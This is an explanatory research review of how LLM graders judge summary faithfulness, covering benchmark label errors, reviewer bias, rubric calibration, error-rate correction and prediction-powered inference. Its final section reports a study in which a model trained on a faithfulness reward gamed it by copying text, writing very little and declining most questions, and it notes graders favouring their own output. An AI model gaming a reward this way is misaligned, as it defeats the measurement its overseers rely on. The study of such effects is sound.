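When a grader and a label disagree, people can review the item again. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers*, starting with 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models graded every item, and at least one verdict differed from the label for 40% of the items. Two researchers then reviewed each of the 344 disputed items for which another model judged the grader's reasoning to be complete, coherent and sound.

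| Finding | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The grader was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Only a fifth of these apparent grader errors were clearly errors. The share would probably be higher among all disputes, since the researchers had selected those in which the grader's reasoning was convincing.

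About 20% of the ambiguous items depended on outside knowledge and 10% on how much rounding to allow. In one item, similar to the green-jacket case, a grader took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same football club. A written rule on outside knowledge or rounding could settle many of these items, so the ambiguity is partly due to the benchmark never stating its criterion. Most of the remaining ambiguous items involved incomplete or indirect information in the document, or wording with several meanings.

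Some of the 117 "wrong" labels may have been right under a stricter rule. The published totals imply that at least about 70 of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. Seo and colleagues don't report how many of those labels came from careless reading and how many from annotators who accepted fewer inferences than the reviewers did.

The trained checker MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine graders after the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

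This comparison may favour large general-purpose models, because four such models determined which labels people would review. The researchers left those four out of the ranking, but o1 probably shares some of their tendencies. If all four models' verdicts matched a wrong label and MiniCheck's did not, nobody reviewed the label, and MiniCheck's correct verdict counted as an error.

The same selection probably explains a strange result on the ambiguous items, where o1 had a macro-F1 of 9 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 14, both far below random guessing. An item could enter this set only if at least one capable model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were almost bound to do badly. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which may also be true.

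### Do a model's reasons sway the reviewers?

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did a similar review of two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote any part of a summary that the article did not support and explain their judgement. Two of the researchers then reviewed the summaries where the two models and the existing label did not all agree. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of about 240 in SummEval.

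In 84 of these cases, both models' answers differed from the label, and the reviewers agreed with the models' answers in 70. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

The reviewers could see the original label and both models' explanations and quotations while they decided. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this can influence decisions. Their published percentages can be converted into counts, which show how strongly the reviewers' decisions followed the models' objections:

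| What the models did | Disputed summaries | Reviewers found unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| At least one quoted unsupported content | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Neither quoted any | 40 | 13 (33%) |

The models may have found real errors that the original annotators overlooked. Reviewers may also find it hard to dismiss a specific objection that comes with a reason and a quotation. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody reviewed the same summaries without seeing the models' output. That output plausibly had some influence, since the TREC judges agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first.

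Seo and colleagues' reviewers also saw the grader's reasoning, and only in cases where another model had found it convincing. The reviewer in *Averaging Bias* saw neither the original labels nor the models' verdicts. But the review covered only sentences that all five models had rejected, so a reviewer who knew the design could guess the models' verdicts.

Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers also used their own definitions of hallucination. Even without being influenced by the models, a reviewer could therefore overturn a label by applying a stricter rule than the original annotators had.

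A better test would show the models' reasons to only some reviewers, chosen at random. It would also include undisputed summaries and some deliberately false objections. If the reviewers who saw the reasons accepted more of the false objections than the others did, the difference would directly measure the bias.

### Rules that the labels don't state

A benchmark's criterion depends partly on how its creators turn ratings into labels. Atasoy and colleagues used standardised versions of SummEval and QAGS-C. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. In QAGS-C, three annotators vote on each sentence, and the summary counts as faithful if every sentence wins a majority. If one of three raters objects mildly to one sentence, the summary fails in SummEval but can pass in QAGS-C. A grader that applied the same rule perfectly to both datasets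 could therefore have different error rates on them.

Annotators who label a whole summary may also be more forgiving than the official rule. *Averaging Bias* tested this with five open models that graded each sentence separately. Suppose a summary has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, with verdicts of 1, 1 and 0. The official rule gives the summary its lowest verdict, 0, while averaging gives it 0.67. If annotators follow the official rule, their labels should correlate better with the lowest verdict than with the average.

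The average correlated better than the lowest verdict for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, the correlations on HaluEval (a benchmark that includes news summaries) were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict.

Grading errors could produce the same pattern. One wrong rejection in a fully supported three-sentence summary changes the lowest verdict from 1 to 0 but lowers the average only to 0.67. The researchers therefore proved that the test is valid if a grader's error rate per sentence is below a threshold, which they calculated for each benchmark. On AggreFact-CNN the threshold is 17.5%, and the estimated error rates were 12% to 16%. But the 95% intervals around those estimates reach 22% to 26%, so the true error rates may be above the threshold.

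The thresholds are not a problem for HaluEval, where the test is valid for any error rate below 50%. However, HaluEval's labels seem to come from how the data was made, with 10,000 original summaries counted as faithful and 10,000 "hallucinated counterparts" as unfaithful. A mismatch between these labels and the strict rule is a problem for anyone using the labels, but it is weak evidence of how people judge summaries.

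Direct checks are more convincing than the correlations. Besides the sentence review described earlier, the researchers looked for faults inside single sentences that people had labelled faithful. All five models rejected at least one part of 13.9% of these sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench, two sets of labelled summaries. The researchers checked ten cases from each set by hand and confirmed a fault in nine of the 20. In one, the sentence says that a resolution passed with unanimous support, while the source says only that "the ayes have it". If a grader caught this error, scoring against the human labels would count it as a false alarm.

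Labels can also be stricter than a faithfulness rule if they require completeness. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared ways of grading an answer against a reference. One method split the answer into claims and checked each one, another judged the answer as a whole, and a third split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them. The possible labels were supported, partially supported and unsupported.

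In ASQA, a dataset of questions that each have several correct answers, the supported answers were copies of the reference, and the partially supported ones contained only half of its short answers. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, accuracy was 57% for checking the answer's claims, 72% for judging the whole answer and 93% for splitting the reference. Checking the answer's claims is a poor way to find omissions because the grader lists only what the answer contains, so its low score here isn't evidence that the method is bad at checking faithfulness.

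Zhang then relabelled 60 items from three datasets by hand and changed nine labels, all on incomplete ASQA answers. One answer gave the date on which the 13th Amendment was ratified but left out the date on which it was passed. Zhang considered such answers supported because everything in them was correct. The table scores the same verdicts against both sets of labels:

| Method | GPT-4.1, strict → looser labels | Gemini Flash Lite, strict → looser labels |
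|---|---|---|
| Check the answer's claims | 49 → 54 of 60 | 48 → 55 of 60 |
| Judge the whole answer | 50 → 53 of 60 | 50 → 53 of 60 |
| Check coverage of the reference | 56 → 51 of 60 | 55 → 52 of 60 |

The order reversed for both graders and for a third, Claude Opus 4.6. With the looser labels, the methods are only one to four items apart, and one person who may have seen the verdicts chose all of those labels. The results are too weak to show which method is best under the looser standard, but they show that changing nine labels can change which method scores highest even when the graders' verdicts stay the same.

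### Relabelling under both criteria

To tell an error from a mismatch, a study has to label the same items under both the grader's criterion and the benchmark's. Suppose a grader rejects a claim that the benchmark labels as supported. Careful new labels under the two criteria can explain the false alarm:

| New label under the grader's criterion | New label under the benchmark's criterion | Explanation |
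|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Supported | The criteria differ |
| Supported | Supported | The grader made an error |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | The original label was wrong |
| Supported | Unsupported | Both the grader and the original label were wrong |

A grader may be told not to use outside facts when the benchmark's human labels allow common knowledge. If the grader rejects "They moved within Yorkshire", which relies on common knowledge, it disagrees with the human label because the criteria differ. If it rejects "Over 200 people changed workplace", it has made an error, because that claim follows from the source under either criterion. Rewriting the instructions to allow common knowledge would fix the first verdict but not necessarily the second.

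Relabelling under both criteria requires each to be written down. Many benchmarks have no precise published criterion, so researchers would have to reconstruct it from the annotators' guidelines and examples. The people who relabel should not see the old labels or the grader's verdicts, and different people should apply each criterion so that one judgement does not influence the other.

A study should also relabel a random sample of the items on which the grader and the benchmark agree. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the factual labels even though it was probably not following its faithfulness prompt, and reviewing only the disagreements would not have revealed this.

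Zhang's 60 items come closest to this design, but they have only one annotator, and the second standard is the annotator's own. A larger study need not take much work. Seo and colleagues' reviewers took about four minutes per item. At that speed, it would take about 24 hours of work in total for two people per criterion to relabel the 91 responses on which GPT-5, with the revised FACTS prompt, disagreed with the human raters. Adding an equal number of undisputed responses would double the time.

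## How is a criterion calibrated against human labels?

Rubric calibration means adjusting a grader's criterion until its verdicts match human labels on a test set. If the labels follow a different rule from the grader's instructions, the adjustment only makes the grader better at applying the wrong rule. Calibration therefore has to start with one written criterion for both the labellers and the grader. A sound procedure has six steps:

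1. Write the criterion, with examples of inferences it accepts and rejects. Without a written rule, nobody can say whether a disagreement is the grader's error or the labeller's.
2. Have at least two people label a sample under that criterion, separately and without seeing the grader's verdicts. This shows how far people agree and keeps the grader from influencing its own test.
3. Set part of the sample aside and run the grader on the rest, with the model version and settings fixed. Any later change in the error rates should then come from the wording.
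4. Sort the disagreements by type of claim and by direction (false alarm or miss). Totals alone can hide two opposite problems.
5. Revise the wording and run the grader again on the same items, to check that the revision did what it was meant to do.
6. Test the final wording once on the items set aside. This guards against a wording that fits the quirks of the first sample.

### Labellers who change their minds

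People often work out what their criterion is only while they apply it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine participants tried EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. Most of them graded a model's attempts to pick out named entities in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant also twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

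Faithfulness labels could drift in the same way. A labeller might reject "The fire caused the closure" in the first summary and accept a similar claim in the fiftieth. The early and late labels would then follow different criteria, so no single set of grader instructions could match both.

A pilot round should reduce this problem. The labellers grade a few dozen texts, discuss the hard cases and revise the criterion, then discard the pilot labels and start again under the final version. One EvalGen participant suggested that everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. The pilot texts should come from several models, because labellers can also fit a criterion too closely to the outputs they see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both domain experts and lay users changed their criteria after seeing outputs, but it does not establish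 how much of this was a real change of standard and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs.

Labellers' standards can also shift between rounds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas in two waves, with some control ideas repeated in both. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings of the control ideas had changed and subtracted that amount from the person's other second-wave ratings. A team that adds new faithfulness labels every few months could include some previously labelled claims in each new batch. If the labellers accept noticeably more of these claims than before, the team should not pool the old and new labels.

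### Sorting the disagreements

Some disagreements with the human labels are not grader errors, and revising the prompt to remove them would make the grader worse. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives an example. Its labels recorded whether an answer had repeated one particular false claim, while the grader's task was to flag any error relative to the source. People reviewed 25 answers that the grader had flagged but that were labeled as avoiding the false claim. In 22 of them, the grader had found a different, real error. Two labels were wrong, one case was unclear, and none of the 25 was a genuine false alarm. Loosening the prompt until the grader passed all 25 answers would have made it miss at least 22 real errors.

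Reviewers should therefore first remove the wrong labels and the cases where the label follows a different criterion. Suppose that 43 clear grader errors remain, that the written criterion accepts deductions and obvious causes, and that it rejects anything that needs outside facts. The counts are invented:

| Type of claim | False alarms | Misses | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3 | 1 | None yet |
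| Facts combined across sentences | 14 | 0 | State that deductions count, and check that the grader receives all the relevant passages |
| Implied cause | 4 | 5 | Add examples of causes to accept and to reject |
| Outside facts | 1 | 12 | Forbid outside facts, and have the grader quote its evidence |
| Added detail | 0 | 3 | None yet |

The totals of 22 false alarms and 21 misses are almost equal, which can obscure the need to change the grader. An instruction to "be strict" would probably reduce the 12 misses on outside facts but add to the 14 false alarms on combined facts. Two specific clauses could reduce both kinds of error.

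### Checking that the new wording works

A grader may ignore a revision to its criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of each grading rule for 1,000 graded responses from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The conversation and the response stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. The researchers checked the rewritten rules by hand, but some may not have been exact opposites, so these rates may be somewhat too low. They are still low enough to make a reversal test worthwhile. If a new clause excludes outside facts, a team can temporarily change it to allow them and see whether the verdicts on claims that rely on such facts change.

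The final test matters because the best of several wordings usually looks better than it is. Suppose a team tries ten wordings on 100 unsupported items, and every wording has a true miss rate of 30%. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 4.6 percentage points (one standard error). If the errors were independent, the lowest of the ten rates would be about 23% on average, and the team would report a seven-point improvement that doesn't exist. The real effect is smaller because different wordings tend to fail on the same items, but the team can only measure how much smaller by using fresh items. If it revises the prompt again after seeing the test result, it needs new test items.

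### How many unsupported items are enough?

The precision of a miss rate depends on how many unsupported items the test contains, however many supported ones there are. A simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two errors and two correct verdicts to the counts first, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With the revised FACTS prompt, GPT-5 missed 22 of 68 unsupported responses:

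adjusted rate = (22 + 2) / (68 + 4) = 0.333

standard error = √(0.333 × 0.667 / 72) = 0.056

95% interval = 0.333 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or 22% to 44%

A test that can't distinguish a 22% miss rate from a 44% miss rate is little help in choosing between wordings. The next table shows how the interval narrows for a grader that misses 20% of the unsupported items in the sample. The last column assumes that one response in five is unsupported.

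| Unsupported items | Misses | 95% interval | Responses to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 9% to 40% | 125 |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | 250 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | 500 |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% | 2,000 |

About 100 unsupported items seems a reasonable minimum for a final test, and 200 is much better if the miss rate will be published or used to correct scores. Finding no misses in a small sample is weak evidence, because the upper limit on the miss rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of unsupported items. A grader that misses none of 30 unsupported items could still have a miss rate of 10%.

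These figures apply only if the items are independent. Claims from the same summary often share a cause of error, so a test on claims should draw on many texts, and the interval should be calculated with the text, rather than the claim, as the unit.

Labelling 500 responses to find 100 unsupported ones takes a lot of work. A team can reduce it by sampling separately from the responses the grader accepted and those it rejected, then weighting each result by the size of its group. Sampling only the rejected responses would leave out every unsupported response that the grader missed, because the grader accepted those. Suppose the grader accepts 650 of 1,000 responses, and people label 100 from each group. They find 10 unsupported responses among the accepted ones and 40 among the rejected ones. The estimated totals are 65 (10% of 650) and 140 (40% of 350), so the miss rate is 65/205, or 32%.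 Without the weights, it would appear to be 10/50, or 20%.

### What has raised agreement

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a calibrated grader. It tests models that answer questions about audio, using questions designed to tempt them into inventing things, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The grader, Qwen3.8-27B, cannot hear the recording. It reads a text description, the question, the model's response and a short rubric for that question in the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". Only half of the questions concern faithfulness to a source, while the rest test knowledge of the world.

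Another model drafted the rubrics, and the researchers revised the wording after comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. Sorting disagreements should produce specific changes like the one in their example, where the clip is solo piano and the question is which violin technique the player uses. A rubric that requires the response to correct the question's mistake would reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", which people would accept. The revised rubric would accept it but still reject any invented detail about a violin.

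The researchers added the parts of the grader one at a time and measured agreement with people after each one. The question-specific rubric gave the largest gain. Six human-labelled examples and a refined prompt each gave a clear further gain, while web search added almost nothing. The complete grader agreed with people on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.797, which was 0.08 below the kappa between two people.

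The wording of the rubric mattered too. Three versions gave kappas of 0.722, 0.781 and 0.797, a range almost as large as the remaining gap to human agreement. If the calculation covered all 1,000 labelled responses, the third version agreed with the human labels on only about eight more responses than the second (90.1% against 89.3%), so it may not be better.

The gap of 0.08 is probably somewhat optimistic. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and prompts on the annotated responses, took the six examples from those same responses, and describe no separate test set. The annotators could also see the rubric while they labelled. This helps the annotators and the grader apply the same criterion, but a badly written rubric could lead both to the same mistake, which would count as agreement.

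FaithJudge, a grader built by Tamber and colleagues, relies on human-labelled examples instead of a rubric. When it grades a summary from *FaithBench*, the prompt includes nine other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and labelled the unsupported parts. With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for its best prompt without examples. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. On RAGTruth, examples also raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses and from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering.

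FaithJudge still flagged too few summaries, 349 compared with the 396 that people flagged. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). Giving it more examples made it catch considerably more errors but also raise slightly more false alarms.

The examples may help partly because different models make the same mistakes about the same article. If three labelled summaries get a date wrong, the grader can catch the same error in a fourth almost without reading the article. This is useful for a benchmark that tests new models on a fixed set of articles, but it is little evidence of how well the grader would do on documents that nobody has labelled.

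*Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* is a vendor's report on its own product, so it calls for some caution. The vendor is Snowflake, which maintains the TruLens library. Its original grading prompt accepted too many unsupported claims on LLM-AggreFact, so its engineers had TextGrad, an automatic prompt optimiser, revise the prompt with a penalty for misses. After 15 rounds, TextGrad had added the line quoted earlier about indirect or implicit evidence and a second line that reserves high scores for clear supporting evidence.

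On about 11,000 claims that the engineers had held back, misses fell from 2,504 to 1,088 and false alarms rose from 561 to 624. That is 22 fewer misses for each extra false alarm, a far better ratio than either FACTS revision achieved. A stricter threshold alone probably wouldn't produce that ratio. However, the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The false alarms and recall imply about 4,600 supported claims before the change and 4,200 after, although the test set was supposedly the same. Recall may be an average over the eleven datasets, which would explain the difference.

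Other teams may find it more useful to know which data worked. The optimiser improved the prompt when it learned from one dataset, RAGTruth, on which the grader made mostly one kind of error, but not when it learned from the whole benchmark or a random sample. Snowflake suggests that consistent errors lead to consistent advice. If so, people also have a reason to sort disagreements by type before they edit a prompt.

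Human-written reference answers and examples help a grader only if they are correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders could recognise correct answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions, so it measured correctness rather than faithfulness. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference answer, 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A wrongly labelled example in a faithfulness prompt could similarly reduce agreement with human labels, so a second person should check the few examples in the prompt especially carefully.

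### Correcting a score for known errors

Even a calibrated grader makes errors, but a team that knows its error rates can correct the average score. The correction reverses the formula introduced with balanced accuracy, q = (1 − f)x + m(1 − x), where q is the share of responses that the grader accepts, x the true share of supported ones, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. Solving for x gives

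x = (q − m) / (1 − f − m)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

The GPT-5 error rates with the two FACTS prompts show what it does. Suppose that a model's responses are truly 80% faithful:

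| | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, f | 18/252 = 7.1% | 69/252 = 27.4% |
| Miss rate, m | 49/68 = 72.1% | 22/68 = 32.4% |
| Supported and accepted, 0.8 × (1 − f) | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Unsupported and accepted, 0.2 × m | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| Measured score, q | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| 1 − f − m | 0.208 | 0.403 |
| Corrected score | (0.887 − 0.721) / 0.208 = 80% | (0.646 − 0.324) / 0.403 = 80% |

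The same responses score 89% with the original prompt and 65% with the revised one, and the formula corrects both scores to 80%. Raw scores are too high when x is below m / (f + m) and too low when x is above it. This threshold is 91% with the original prompt, so nearly every model looks better than it is, and 54% with the revised prompt, so most models look worse than they are.

The recovery is exact only because the example assumes the error rates are known exactly. In practice they are estimates, and the formula divides any error in the estimates by 1 − f − m. If the calibration sample had given a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 7.1% for the original prompt, the corrected score would have been 93%. An error of the same size with the revised prompt would have given 86%. When 1 − f − m is close to zero, the grader accepts supported and unsupported responses at almost the same rate, so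 no formula can recover much from its verdicts.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in f and m. For a very large number of graded responses, its approximate standard error is

√[(1 − x)² m(1 − m)/U + x² f(1 − f)/S] / (1 − f − m)

where U and S are the numbers of unsupported and supported items in the calibration sample. With the 68 unsupported and 252 supported FACTS responses, and the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the interval around the corrected 80% runs from about 66% to 97% with the original prompt and from 68% to 93% with the revised one. Grading a million more responses would not narrow either interval.

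By comparison, 320 human labels on responses from the model under test would give an interval of about nine points without a grader. For an interval of ten points, a team would need about 250 human labels if it used them directly. With GPT-5 and the revised prompt, it would need about 1,900 labels in the calibration sample, including about 400 "unsupported" labels.

Correction is therefore worthwhile only if the grader is good or one calibration sample is used for many models. For a model that is 80% faithful, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that correction works better than using the same labels to evaluate the model directly only when both of the grader's error rates are below about 11%. FaithJudge, with error rates of 19% and 13%, would not meet that condition. Neither did any of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models'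 answers, though a grader did on an easier benchmark.

The correction works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations of a grader with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### When error rates do not carry over

Reusing one calibration sample assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on every model and subject, which is often doubtful. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 27B had a wrong-acceptance rate of 4% on general-knowledge questions and 15% on school maths, based on 100 verdicts each. All the maths errors involved units. Graders may also favour their own output. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

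Differences in response length are another reason to doubt the correction in faithfulness grading. The earlier grader with a 3% false-alarm rate per sentence fails 14% of fully supported 5-sentence responses and 46% of 20-sentence ones. Suppose a team measures f as 14% and the miss rate as 30% on the short responses, then applies the correction to a model that writes 20 sentences and never adds anything unsupported. The grader accepts 54% of that model's responses, so the corrected score is (0.54 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.14 − 0.30), or about 44%. The true score is 100%, so the corrected score is further off than the uncorrected 54%.

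Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology. With Mistral Large as the grader, 1 − f − m was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The estimated lead for Gemma depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
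|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Shared error rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction, further from the truth than the raw scores. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends calculating 1 − f − m for each model before sharing a calibration sample. A clear difference between the values is a reason not to share, but sharing can mislead even without one. In maths, the values showed no clear difference and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate, yet correction with shared rates put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

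### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to improve on them. People label a random sample of the responses from the model under test, and the grader judges both this sample and a much larger set from the same model. The estimate is

estimate = H + λ(G − g)

where H is the share of the sample that people accept, g is the share of the sample that the grader accepts, and G is the share of the larger set that the grader accepts. The weight λ sets how much the grader counts. The original method uses λ = 1, while a refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

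For example, suppose people accept 78% of 200 responses. GPT-5 with the revised prompt accepts 62% of the same responses and 64.6% of 5,000 others. The grader's lower acceptance rate on the 200 suggests that they were slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should go up. With λ = 1, it would be 80.6%. The best λ for a grader with these error rates is only about 0.28, which gives 78.7%.

The benefit depends on how well the grader discriminates. Given unlimited graded responses from a model that is 80% faithful, GPT-5's verdicts with the revised prompt would make 200 human labels about as informative as 226. A grader with error rates of 10% in both directions would make them about as informative as 430. A poor grader does little harm because λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, a protection that the Rogan–Gladen formula lacks.

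The disadvantage is that each model needs its own labelled sample. If the labels come from a set with a different share of faithful responses, prediction-powered inference is biased, but the Rogan–Gladen formula is not, as long as f and m stay the same. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ avoids this bias only if λ = 1 / (1 − f − m), which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

In the biology comparison, only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, but it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that just excludes the true lead of 4.8. It did better in maths, where its intervals contained the true difference. For one important comparison between two models, labelling a sample from each and using PPI++ therefore seems safest, though the result needs caution if the grader is as weak as the one in biology.

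### What to report

A published faithfulness score should come with enough information for readers to judge the grader. Fiedler recommends stating whether the score is raw or corrected, how many human labels were used for the correction, and whether the labelled responses came from the model under test. The report should also give both error rates, f and m, with intervals, separately for each model in a comparison. It should state what each interval covers, because an interval based only on the number of graded responses leaves out the uncertainty in f and m. If 1 − f − m is small or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable number.

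The bootstrap can include all of this uncertainty by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for another task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. People had labelled 164 of the pairs, and GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers corrected their results with the Rogan–Gladen formula and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the 82 papers and drawing new error rates. Resampling whole papers allows for pairs from the same paper being related. The researchers state their main assumption, that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

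Agreement among graders is no substitute for human labels. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models grading one another can come to agree among themselves while moving away from human judgement. It recommends comparing graders with human or task-based criteria and reporting what the rubric covers.

A report of faithfulness scores should also include the full text of the criterion, the instructions given to the labellers and the agreement between them. For the worked example with the revised prompt, the numbers could be reported compactly as: "The grader accepted 64.6% of the model's responses. On 320 human-labelled responses from other models, it wrongly rejected 27% of the supported ones (95% interval 22–33%) and wrongly accepted 32% of the unsupported ones (22–44%). The corrected score is 80% (68–93%), assuming the grader has the same error rates on this model's responses."

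## When should a grader accept inference?

Calibration can make a grader follow a written criterion, but someone still has to decide which inferences the criterion should allow. Hardly anyone wants a grader to reject "The factory shut in early March", but people disagree about claims such as "The fire caused the closure", which most readers would infer from the Leeds source even though it gives no cause.

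### The case for a literal criterion

The main advantage of a literal criterion is that anyone can check the verdict. A grader that accepts "The Leeds plant closed on 3 March" can quote the matching sentence in the source. If it accepts "The fire caused the closure", it can quote the same sentence, but the reader must then decide whether that sentence justifies the conclusion.

A literal rule also leaves less room for the grader to rely on outside knowledge. The graders that Ding and colleagues tested often did this, apparently without detecting it. A grader that has to find an equivalent statement in the source is more likely to detect that one is missing. And if it accepts no inferences, an invented detail can't pass as a reasonable inference.

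*AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical documents, uses a fully literal rule for these reasons. Its grader accepts a statement only if it is "explicitly and unambiguously stated in the document". Anything that needs inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge counts as not entailed.

Read strictly, this rule rejects "Over 200 people changed workplace", although the source entails it. Summaries contain many such claims, because combining facts is a large part of summarising. A deduction seems almost as easy to check as a quotation, provided the grader quotes every sentence it used. This supports using an entailment criterion rather than a literal one.

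A matching passage doesn't guarantee support either. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica (a kind of splint) and immediately changed their mind, but two of the scribes recorded it as treatment given. A grader that stopped at the first matching words could accept that claim.

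### Does strict scoring reward copying?

A sentence copied from the source passes almost any criterion, so a model trained or selected for its faithfulness score may learn to copy. *FEQA* (2020) observed that summarisers that copy whole sentences are largely faithful, while those that write their own sentences are less faithful.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested how copying affects faithfulness ratings by training the summarisation model BART on four groups of examples, ranked by how much they copied from the source. On a set of news headlines, the share of words taken from the source rose from 50% to 87% across the four models, and human ratings of faithfulness rose from 72% to 89%. Two published methods for improving faithfulness scored better than ordinary BART, but not consistently better than a model that copied as much. Ladhak and colleagues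 therefore proposed measuring "effective faithfulness", the gain over a baseline with the same amount of copying.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show what happens when the score becomes a training reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of sentences that an automatic checker found supported. The table gives results on ASQA, in per cent except for length:

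| Training | Faithfulness score | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

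With the plain reward, the model reached an almost perfect score by copying more and writing very little. The penalties stopped the extra copying, but the model then avoided risk in other ways. With the copying penalty, it declined most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences had so little content that the checker accepted them given only the question.

The checker was not simply biased towards copied text. In human labels on RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that are supported, the faithfulness score is

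score = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

At the human-labelled rates, increasing ρ from 20% to 80% raises the score from 89.9% to 96.0%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues' checker accepts paraphrase, so this incentive exists even without a literal criterion, though a literal criterion should make it stronger. If it also rejected one in five of the supported sentences the model wrote itself, s_a would fall from 87.8% to 70.2%, and the gap between copied and self-written sentences would grow from about 10 points to 28. The size of the effect in practice is unknown because no published study appears to have trained the same model under both kinds of criterion.

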